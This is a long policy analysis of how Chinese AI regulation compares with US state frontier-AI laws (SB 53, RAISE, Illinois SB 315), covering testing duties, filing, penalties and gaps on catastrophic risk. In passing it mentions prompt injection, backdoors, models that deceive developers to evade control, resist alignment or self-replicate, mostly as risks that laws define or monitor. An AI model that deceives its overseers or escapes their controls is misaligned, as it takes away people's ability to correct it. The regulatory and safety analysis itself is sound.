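| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 21 (7.0%) | 12 (4.0%) |

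Version A fails because it refused 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, and the limit is 15. Appendix B groups the four tests of the model into one item, "model output safety", and failing any of them makes the whole item non-compliant. Version B passes all four, so it complies with the item if the provider also meets the requirements on documents, accuracy measures and labelling. The standard is designed to balance safety against usefulness, and here version B can comply even though it gave more risky answers than version A in the human check (81 compared with 62).

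The 90% requirement applies to the sample as a whole, with no minimum for any single risk. Suppose a 2,000-question bank contains only the required 50 questions on terrorism and extremism. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that gave risky answers to all 25 and clean answers to everything else would score 97.5%. In the refusal test, a sample of 300 from a 500-question bank would include about 12 such questions. If the model answered all 12 and refused the rest, its refusal rate would be 96%, and it would also pass.

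Such a model would still break the separate requirement to refuse clearly extreme questions, and an official who tried it would probably notice. But the pass rate alone would not reveal the problem. Analysts should therefore be careful about equating a 90% pass rate with a threshold in a frontier safety framework, which usually applies to a single dangerous capability.

The figures also differ in status. The main text says that providers "shall" meet the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate for answers. The other pass rates, the sample sizes and the question bank sizes appear only in Appendix B, which the standard labels as reference material. A few provisions in the main text use the weaker *yi* ("should"), including one on publicly disclosing which foundation model a service uses. Appendix B marks that disclosure as optional.

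The provider writes the questions and may grade the answers, which limits what a good score proves. The standard is also meant as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators, who could ask harder questions. Jia Kai, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, wrote that the effect of TC260-003, the standard's predecessor, would depend on how regulators, developers and evaluators understood and applied it. CSET questions how far the stricter measures in the final standard can be enforced, given fierce competition and rapid model releases in China.

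### Duties after launch

Providers still have obligations after filing. Under the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities. During an inspection, the provider must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. Regulators can therefore obtain information that the provider has never published.

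Under the standard, a provider should also monitor inputs continuously for attacks such as prompt injection, the use of hidden or deceptive instructions to try to take control of the model. It should check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and keep emergency measures ready. The number of staff monitoring the service must suit its size. Users need a way to complain and a way to stop the provider from training on what they type. If the opt-out is in a menu, it must be no more than four clicks from the main screen.

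After an "important" update or upgrade, the provider must itself organise another safety assessment, covering the same Appendix A risks. The standard does not define "important", which leaves considerable discretion to a company that updates its model every few weeks. The duty is still useful for comparison because it shows that Chinese testing requirements can apply again after the first launch.

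### Where the scope of these rules ends

Article 2 excludes companies, research institutions and other organisations that develop or use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the public within the territory". This exclusion matters at least as much to a comparison as the duties do.

A company that uses a new model only internally therefore has no assessment duty under the Interim Measures, even if the model writes code or runs experiments for months before any public launch. The Chinese security assessment has no equivalent to an American company's promise to test a model before internal use. It is less clear whether the duty applies to a company that sells a model to other businesses. The definition includes API providers, but Article 2 still requires a service to the public, so an API open to any developer seems easier to bring within the rules than a private contract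 with one bank.

Research that involves no public service is also excluded, though other rules may apply to it. The April 2026 ethics review measures concern "artificial intelligence science and technology activities", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. An analyst should check those measures before recording that no rule covers a research project, but should not treat an ethics review as a model test.

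Open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, is the most uncertain case. Article 2 does not mention it. Anyone who uses the weights to run a public service in China becomes a provider, but it is unclear whether publishing them is itself a "service". A regulator could perhaps treat the original developer as a technical supporter under the deep synthesis rules. The standard's section on models that run on users' own devices does not resolve the uncertainty either. It requires activation through an official channel, a security module and regular updates, which are hard to impose on people who download the weights.

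An open-weight developer such as DeepSeek therefore needs separate rows for its public chatbot and its downloadable model. The chatbot's filing does not establish which duties apply to the download, and the chatbot's assessment does not show how the model behaves after someone else has removed its safeguards.

The Interim Measures don't cover services offered only abroad, even if the developer is Chinese. "Within the territory" means mainland China, according to a CSET translator's note on the same term in the standard, so a service available only in Hong Kong isn't covered either. The measures do cover foreign companies that serve the mainland public, and they let the CAC arrange technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. Han Kun Law Offices had already advised in a February 2023 note, before the Interim Measures existed, that foreign companies must file their algorithms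 if they provide qualifying services in China. An analyst who tests a Chinese company's overseas app may therefore be testing a product that the Chinese assessment never covered.

### What the amended Cybersecurity Law adds

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 is the law's first provision on AI. Under it, the state supports research on AI and algorithms, promotes training data resources and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision.

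The state is the subject of all those verbs. Article 20 names no developer, sets no triggering condition and requires no particular test, so it creates no duty for companies. But regulators can cite this statute when they write more specific AI rules.

The general amendments matter more to AI companies. Anyone running an online chatbot is a "network operator" under the law and must protect its systems and deal with prohibited content. The amendments raised the fines for failing to do so.

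### Human-like interaction services

In 2026, regulators also began to address emotional dependence on chatbots. The CAC and four other bodies issued interim measures on human-like interaction services on 10 April, effective 15 July. Article 2 covers public services in mainland China, such as AI companions, that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures do not cover services without such interaction, such as customer service bots.

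The measures create these main duties for providers:

- carry out a security assessment at launch and again when user numbers reach set thresholds;
- take measures against addiction;
- give minors and elderly users extra protection;
- intervene when a user is at risk;
- obtain consent before using users' data for training.

*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes these as China's first rules to treat manipulation through human-like behaviour as the core risk. It also covers a CAC draft on "digital virtual humans", which would extend regulation to AI characters with a visual form.

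The assessment trigger based on user numbers is a notable addition, since GB/T 45654-2025 ties reassessment to changes in the model. Regulators evidently accept that a service can become riskier as it grows, even if the model stays the same. For catastrophic risk, the finding is again "present but about a different risk".

### Which law provides which penalty

The recording sheet lists the sanction for skipping a security assessment as "not yet traced". Article 21 of the Interim Measures sets out most of it. Officials must first apply any penalty in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Science and Technology Progress Law or another statute or administrative regulation. If none of these sets a penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case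 is serious, they can suspend the service. The Interim Measures do not set a fine of their own.

| Source of the penalty | Breach | Heaviest penalty listed for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | A breach for which no statute or administrative regulation provides a penalty | Suspension of the service |
| Algorithm rule | Failing to file an algorithm, or filing false information | Fine of 100,000 yuan and suspension of information updates |
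| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | Failing to deal with prohibited content, with especially serious consequences | Fine of 10 million yuan; closure of the service or loss of licence also possible |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | Failing to protect networks, with especially serious consequences such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions | Fine of 10 million yuan |
| Data Security Law | Breaching the rules on core state data and harming national sovereignty, security or development interests | Fine of 10 million yuan; closure or loss of licence also possible |
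| Personal Information Protection Law | Serious unlawful handling of personal information | Fine of 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover; closure or loss of licence also possible |

The maximum fine under Chinese AI law depends on the violation, though summaries often give only one figure, usually the largest. Generative AI providers risk losing 5% of turnover only if they seriously mishandle personal information. A provider that only fails to file its algorithm faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, which is small for a large technology company, but the suspension of a popular service could cost it far more.

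A single breach can fall under more than one law. If a chatbot leaks users' medical histories, the Personal Information Protection Law applies to the mishandled data, and the Cybersecurity Law may apply to the weak security behind the leak. The analyst should enter each penalty beside the duty it enforces and should not add the maximum penalties together. The sanction entry in the assessment row is then "warning, public criticism, correction order or suspension under Article 21, unless a statute provides another penalty".

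## Checking which Chinese state documents address catastrophic risk

A chatbot can pass China's security assessment without anyone measuring whether it could help build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Several other Chinese state documents discuss those dangers, and a reader could easily mistake that discussion for a requirement to test for them. American company frameworks mainly cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that deceive people, copy themselves or automate AI research. An analyst can ask four questions to check whether a Chinese document covers one of these risks in the same way.

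1. Does it name the capability? A ban on content that promotes terrorism does not.
2. Does it tell a developer to do something about the capability, such as test for it or hold back a model?
3. Does the duty apply early enough? A rule triggered by an incident cannot require a test before release.
4. What happens to a developer that ignores it?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is "no", the document contains no equivalent of the American duty. The fourth answer goes in the "legal force" field of the recording sheet.

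| Document | Status | Catastrophic risks named | Act expected of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 (September 2024) | Guidance | Weapons knowledge, loss of control | General safety advice |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Guidance | The same, in more detail | Regular testing, including for loss of control |
| AI Safety Standards System (January 2025) | Draft plan | Only through its link to the framework | None; it plans the committee's own work |
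| Emergency response guidelines for generative AI (September 2025) | Voluntary practice guide | AI-generated cyberattacks; little on other frontier risks | Prepare for, detect, handle and review incidents |
| National Emergency Response Plan (February 2025) | Plan of the Party and State Council | "Artificial intelligence security" incidents | None in the passage on AI |
| Shanghai standard on evaluating multimodal models | Draft of a recommended standard | Malware, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication, self-improvement | Evaluate help with cyberattacks |
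| Shenzhen AI regulation (2022) | Binding local regulation | None | Assess high-risk applications in advance |

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. Its stated purposes were to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 statement of its international position on AI, and to promote consensus among governments, companies and other organisations. Geopolitechs divides the framework's risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its applications, and indirect effects on society and the environment. The second group includes access to knowledge about nuclear or biochemical weapons. The third includes the extreme case of an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control, as well as job losses and the electricity use of data centres.

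Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) explains that the new version kept the old structure but refined the classification of risks and introduced principles for grading them. It also replaced general advice with more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life. During research and development, for example, a developer should be able to restore an earlier version of a model.

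Two passages in version 2.0 matter most for catastrophic risk. Article 3.2.3 warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". This is a risk of misuse, in which people obtain dangerous knowledge that the authorities can no longer contain. An analyst who searches for "loss of control" should not count it as a passage about AI systems escaping their developers. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes the addition of these weapons as part of a significant evolution in the risks covered, though the Communist Party's focus on information content remains.

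The other passage, Article 5.11, concerns AI systems themselves. Most of it covers international consensus and safeguards on the use of AI in weapons-related fields. But according to the Future of Life Institute, it also requires developers to regularly test their models for loss-of-control risk. Article 6.1.9 recommends regular safety evaluations more generally, with the developer defining the objectives and scope before each one.

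The testing passage in Article 5.11 names a risk, a developer and an act, which brings it closer to an American company's promise than anything else in China's national documents. But the word "requires" is misleading because the framework has no legal force. TC260 also did not specify which tests to run, which results would be alarming or how a developer should respond to them. A developer could run one weak test a year, take no action on the result and still claim to follow the article. The analyst should therefore record a voluntary duty to test, but not a threshold or a duty to stop.

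The framework's place in the ranking of Chinese instruments is slightly uncertain. In an announcement translated by Geopolitechs, the CAC calls version 2.0 a "technical document" of TC260, the same label that TC260-003 carried. Judged by that label alone, the framework would rank sixth instead of seventh. The Future of Life Institute classes it as policy guidance, which fits its contents better because TC260-003, unlike the framework, contained criteria that a regulator could apply to a filing.

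Guidance can still influence companies. The Future of Life Institute notes that alignment with state priorities affects eligibility for subsidies, tax incentives, pilot projects and government contracts. A developer might therefore run the tests in Article 5.11 to stay in favour with the state. That possibility is a good reason to look for evidence of testing, but it does not change the entry for legal force.

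### TC260's plans for further standards

In January 2025, TC260 released a draft "AI Safety Standards System", which lists existing and future standards for putting the framework into practice. The draft only organises the committee's work, though it could eventually lead to duties for developers. The Future of Life Institute reads Framework 2.0 as a sign that the government intends to set national standards for frontier risks soon.

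The committee's priorities for 2026 give that reading limited support. AI Safety in China lists six:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications;
- assessing the maturity of AI security capabilities;
- human-like interaction services;
- the safety of AI agents;
- AI safety guardrails;
- data security and personal information.

None of these titles mentions weapons or tests for dangerous capabilities. The standards on agents and guardrails could include such tests, so an analyst should check their drafts as they appear. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that the list covers only the most immediate priorities and that the committee's working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards in May. A separate recommended standard on evaluating the alignment of large language models (how well their behaviour matches human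 intentions) was under review when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence.

### The two emergency documents

The Party's Central Committee and the State Council, which have much higher authority than TC260, issued the National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. The plan lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas for "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues define a catastrophe as an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and they take the listing as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks.

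The inference is reasonable but not very strong. Network data security is on the same list, and most data breaches cause no deaths, so being listed does not prove that officials expect mass casualties. The passage also doesn't specify which AI incidents they have in mind. It does show that the national emergency system covers AI, which would make it easier for officials to write more specific rules later.

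TC260's emergency response guidelines are more specific but less authoritative. They sort incidents into ten categories, taken from an existing recommended standard, and four levels of severity. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering, and backdoors. Under the guidelines, providers should prepare for emergencies, monitor their services, respond quickly to incidents, and review their response afterwards.

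Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from a social enterprise that works on AI safety, says the guidelines lay procedural and institutional foundations but refer only briefly to frontier risks. The guidelines also fall short on the third question. An American framework would call for testing, before release, whether a model could help someone plan an attack, but a provider could follow the guidelines' advice on detecting and handling an attack without having done that test.

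### The Shanghai draft and the Shenzhen regulation

The most detailed Chinese list of dangerous capabilities is in a draft standard from Shanghai on evaluating the safety of multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. Article 5.8 lists generating malicious software, helping with biological or chemical weapons, behaving deceptively, and tending towards self-replication or self-improvement. The list is very close to that in an American framework.

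The required evaluation is much narrower. Article 6.1.8 covers only how much a model could help with cyberattacks, through malicious code, phishing emails, password cracking, exploiting software vulnerabilities, and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). Under Article 7, the evaluator sets up a committee, decides the scope, runs the tests and writes a report that analyses errors and suggests improvements.

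Suppose a developer follows the draft exactly when evaluating a model that writes poor malware but gives expert advice on growing a dangerous virus. The evaluation would find little wrong, because Article 6.1.8 does not require testing for such advice. An analyst who read only Article 5.8 would wrongly record a duty to test for biological weapons. The recording sheet should therefore cite the clause that requires the test, never just the clause that lists the risks.

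Even the cyber evaluation is not yet a duty, because the document is a draft that would become a recommended standard if adopted. The Future of Life Institute considers the draft's final scope, national adoption and effect outside Shanghai uncertain. The right entry for cyberattacks is "draft, no legal force", with a note that the content matches.

Shenzhen's 2022 regulation is binding local law, but it names no catastrophic capability. Article 66 subjects high-risk AI applications to advance assessment and risk warnings without specifying which risks a provider must assess. The regulation also does not cover the main models of Z.ai, which is in Beijing, or of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are in Zhejiang. The Future of Life Institute describes local AI regulations as mostly promotional and says that noncompliance is more likely to lead to the loss of subsidies or access to pilot schemes than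 to a penalty.

### What the missing national rule means

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that no binding national regulation and no national standard, mandatory or recommended, explicitly addressed frontier AI risks or set out how to assess them. The documents above don't contradict this, because the governance framework and the emergency guidelines are neither regulations nor national standards, and the Shanghai and Shenzhen texts are local.

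"Explicitly" is an important qualification, because a regulator's general powers or the catch-all in GB/T 45654-2025 might still reach some cases.

The finding also does not justify giving every American duty the same entry. Testing before release is still "present but about a different risk". But no national rule contains anything comparable to a company's promise to withhold a model that crosses a capability threshold, so the entry for that duty is "not found" if a search of company and industry documents also turns up nothing.

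The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so an analyst has to check what came later. On 15 July, TC260 released a draft national standard for grading the security of AI applications. China Briefing (2026) explains that a developer or operator would classify an application by its setting, task, and degree of capability and autonomy, then combine the probability and severity of harm to choose one of five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major". The draft might lead to stricter duties for applications at the upper levels, but China Briefing expects later rules to impose any such duties. The draft grades applications, but a model can have a dangerous capability before anyone has built an application with it.

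Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on 10 September that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI, and on 23 September it covered TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. Both are further signs of official concern, but added risks or stronger language in version 3.0 would not by themselves overturn the finding, because the first two versions already named catastrophic risks without creating legal duties. An analyst should check whether version 3.0 specifies a test, a threshold and a developer that must act, and then whether a binding rule elsewhere relies on those passages.

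A set of expert-written draft AI laws and China's new export controls on AI, both from October 2026, need similar care. AI Safety in China reported that, earlier in the year, scholars at Nanjing University had proposed a short "basic law" that would leave the specifics to later regulations. Expert proposals like these rank below even an official draft because no lawmaking body has adopted them. Export controls can bind developers, but restricting the transfer of technology abroad does not require developers to test it, so an analyst should count the controls only if they also require an assessment of dangerous capabilities. On the present evidence, the July finding appears to stand.

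### The proposal to require frontier safety frameworks

Zhang and colleagues want regulators to fill the gap by making company-style frameworks compulsory. They start from Xi Jinping's call, at a Politburo study session in April 2025, for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. China's Emergency Response Law already divides such work into four phases, and TC260 adopted the same phases in its guidelines. In their view, the early phases lack technical content.

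| Phase | Measures that Zhang and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set capability thresholds with safeguards for each; share information on threats; open reporting channels; develop standard tests |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly; watch for suspicious queries; watch computing clusters for AI systems copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Restrict access to a dangerous model; fix the fault; report the incident |
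| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without assigning blame; revise safety policies; rehearse past incidents |

Frontier safety frameworks mainly serve the first two phases. Thresholds let developers know in advance what to prepare for, and tests show when a model is approaching one. Zhang and colleagues compare this approach to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which limit losses.

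The proposal would add the requirement to the filing procedure in two places. Providers already have to keep documents on their training data, labelling and monitoring, and they would also have to keep a frontier safety framework. They would have to test for catastrophic risks in addition to the 31 risks already covered. At a minimum, the framework would identify several thresholds above the model's current abilities and the extra safeguards that each would trigger. The tests could be those that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, already runs. Regulators could let developers choose their own thresholds, as California does, or set the thresholds and safeguards themselves.

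For example, a developer might have a model that cannot yet guide a beginner through making a pathogen. The developer's framework would state which test result would show that a later model could, and how the developer would then restrict access. When the developer filed the later model, the regulator could check its test result against the framework. Today a Chinese regulator would have neither the framework nor the test result.

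The proposal's fit with the emergency system is a good argument for it, since officials could adopt an American practice as an application of their own law. The proposal fits the filing procedure less completely, because a rule attached to filing would have the same gaps on internal use and downloadable weights. Some of the loss-of-control risks in American frameworks could also arise before public launch. Zhang and colleagues describe emergency preparedness as covering all of research and development, and to cover that, regulators would need a trigger earlier than filing.

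The proposal has other limits, several of which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Frameworks work best for dangers that people can anticipate and measure. They depend on good tests, sensible thresholds and companies that keep their commitments, while government-run systems can become rigid. Zhang and colleagues treat Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment as a reason to make such promises legally binding. The argument is persuasive on this point, because a company could no longer drop a threshold that a regulator had set. But if developers chose their own thresholds, they could still set them too high.

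### Changing the assessment through a new standard

A more modest approach would leave company frameworks out of the rules and change only the criteria for the existing assessment. *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, suggested that a forthcoming standard for safety self-assessments could be relevant to frontier safety. Because providers already assess themselves against TC260's criteria, a new standard could add a test for dangerous capabilities without new legislation.

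The committee has since had a chance to do this, but it left dangerous capabilities out of GB/T 45654-2025. The omission is more striking because, according to Zhang and colleagues, a February 2024 draft of the requirements told providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI and mentioned self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons.

Zhang and colleagues cite that draft as a precedent for adding such risks now. It shows that the drafters considered these risks and still produced a standard with no test for them. Paying close attention is also a weak duty, because no one could say whether a provider had failed to do it.

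Li and Cui argue that a standard cannot create a new legal duty. If they are right, a new standard that required testing for weapons capabilities might go too far beyond the Interim Measures, and one that required companies to maintain a framework would go further still. Regulators could avoid this problem by amending the Interim Measures first, and might cite the Cybersecurity Law's new provision on AI risk monitoring and assessment as their basis.

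They would also have to decide whom to cover. China had registered more than 700 generative AI models by the end of 2025, according to China Briefing, and many are presumably too weak to justify expensive tests for biological or autonomous capabilities. A workable rule would need a cut-off based on computing power, measured ability or something similar. The current filing rules have no such cut-off.

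### Whether the regulators would do it

The main doubt is about motivation, given the priority on economic growth that the Carnegie Endowment described. Geopolitechs observes that the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and that academic debates on governance seem to have little influence on policy. On that view, updating a non-binding framework every year lets the CAC stay influential without committing itself.

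More recent accounts suggest that the government is undecided. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said AI safety had risen much higher on the official agenda, but the government had not made up its mind about it. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the current rules in similar terms to the Future of Life Institute. In an interview reported in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), she said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government, and does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

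Another doubt is whether the CAC has the right expertise, since it built its AI rules on its experience with online content. This seems easier to answer, because other state bodies have relevant skills. In July 2025, CAICT examined 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu for the safety of the code they generate, and rated two high risk. One concern was how often non-professionals succeeded in producing complete attack code, which is the kind of result an American framework would use. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT's November 2025 report also had a separate category for "frontier risks", including models that resist alignment.

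But CAICT answers to MIIT, while the CAC runs the filing system. CAICT's evaluations are voluntary, and most of the results it reports are anonymous. MIIT and the CAC would have to agree on who runs the tests and how a bad result affects a launch before the tests could become a condition of filing. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither China nor the United States has a settled system for combining its agencies' work on frontier AI.

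The decision may matter more in China than in a country where companies set their own safety agenda. If Chinese frontier laboratories treat safety mainly as compliance, as the Asia Society reports, they have little reason to run expensive tests that the filing procedure does not require. The same attitude would help regulators if they added the tests, because developers already have staff and routines for meeting whatever the assessment requires.

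## Tracing American duties through state law and federal action

Until recently, an American developer could break its own safety framework with little legal risk. California's SB 53 changed that for the largest companies when it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have adopted laws built on the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An analyst who reads only company policies will therefore miss binding duties in the United States as well as in China. Most federal actions on AI safety put no duty on developers.

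### Which developers and risks the state laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

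Only large developers have to publish a framework, but smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In all three states, however, the civil penalties for breaching those duties apply only to large developers. For a smaller company, the analyst should enter "not yet traced" as the sanction until they have searched other laws, such as consumer protection statutes.

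None of these definitions depends on a developer's nationality. New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. It could therefore bind a Chinese company such as Alibaba if the company trained a large enough model and offered it to New Yorkers. Collecting a penalty from a company with few American assets would be harder.

The three laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

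- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

An attack may fall outside the definition's item on cyberattacks if a hacker closely directs the model throughout, because a human is then overseeing it. Company frameworks often cover a model's help with such attacks. But the laws define a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so it is unclear whether a state could penalise a company for breaking a promise about human-directed hacking.

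### How SB 53 makes a company's promise enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics: outside standards, capability thresholds, safeguards, reviews before release or extensive internal use, third-party assessors, updates, the security of unreleased model weights, incident response, internal governance, and risks from internal use.

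California's legislature left the content of the framework to the company and did not set a capability threshold or prescribe a test. If a developer writes in its framework that it will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, skipping the test breaches SB 53, even though California never required that test. The attorney general can then sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

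The analyst needs two rows on the recording sheet to show this.

| Field | Row for the statutory duty | Row for the company's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Every large frontier developer | The developer that made the promise |
| Required act | Publish a framework and follow it | Test for help with biological weapons before release |
| Level | State (California) | Company |
| Legal force | Binding | Binding through another rule (SB 53) |
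| Who can change it | The legislature | The company |

An analyst who read only the statutory row might conclude that California requires tests for biological weapons, while one who read only the company's row would think the same tests were voluntary.

The word "approaches" allows weak frameworks. A company could arguably cover the topic of third-party assessors by writing that it seldom uses them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten topics, so a vague answer is somewhat riskier.

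SB 53 adds duties that do not depend on what a company has promised. Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. China's Interim Measures have no equivalent requirement for models that a company uses only internally.

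Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The internal-use summaries are also exempt from public records requests. Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report dangers or breaches to the attorney general, and SB 53 bars their employers from retaliating. Illinois has a similar protection, but New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

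### When a company weakens its own framework

SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the act sets no standard for the justification.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain biological threshold until outside testers have checked the safeguards. On 1 March, the developer changes the framework to let its own staff check them instead. The legal result depends on what else the developer does and when.

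| Developer's conduct | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Releases the model in February without outside testing | Breach of its own framework |
| Publishes the new version with a justification on 1 March, then releases the model after an internal check | No breach |
| Releases the model on 3 March after an internal check, then publishes the new version on 30 March | Unclear |
| Releases the model on 3 March and never publishes the new version | Breach of the duty to publish, and possibly of its framework |
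| Removes all discussion of third-party assessors | The framework no longer covers one of the ten topics, so it does not comply |

The third case is unclear because the act does not specify which version binds a company between adopting a change and publishing it. The developer could argue that it followed the framework it had adopted and met the 30-day deadline. The attorney general could reply that the duty is to follow a published framework, and the only published version still required outside testing. Leaving the old version online might also mislead the public about the company's compliance, which is a separate violation unless the company acted reasonably and in good faith.

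The second case matters more in practice. A company that expects to miss its own standard can lower it first, publish its reasons and avoid any penalty. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, was the kind of change the act allows. SB 53 does not make a company's promises permanent duties, but it does make it harder to weaken a framework quietly, since the public gets the new text and a stated reason.

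The penalty may not stop a determined company either. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to face one. The total fine could depend on how courts count violations, for example whether releasing one model without three promised tests is one violation or three.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. She signed an amendment containing the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The table shows where the statutes differ.

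| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred |
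| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Main recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | Not required by SB 53 | Not required | Every year |
| Filing of company details | None | Every two years | Every year |
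| Maximum civil penalty for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The deadlines apply to fewer events than the term "critical safety incident" suggests. Under all three laws, unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only kind of incident that a developer must report before any harm occurs is a model deceiving the developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

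New York's filing requirement registers companies rather than assessing their models, so comparing it with Chinese filing could easily mislead. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, but not training data or test results. Illinois has nearly the same requirement. The duty is binding in both states, which can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

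New York's new office can also write regulations, and it may consider requiring further reports or publications. These rules could add duties that are not in the statute, so an analyst should check for them during 2027. There is less to search at the local level, because California bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

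Older summaries of these laws can also describe duties that never took effect. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains that the original RAISE Act required annual safety reviews and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A California Assembly committee analysis lists changes that narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

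### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, the kind of requirement that California had dropped. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes this as a first for a US state AI law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with earlier laws that rely solely on documents written by developers.

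The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of the published documents and other materials it reasonably needs. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

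The auditor checks whether the company complied with the act's section on frameworks, including whether it followed its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to decide whether the company's thresholds are sensible or its models are safe. A developer with a very high threshold for biological risk could therefore get a clean report while releasing a model that another company would have to withhold under its own framework.

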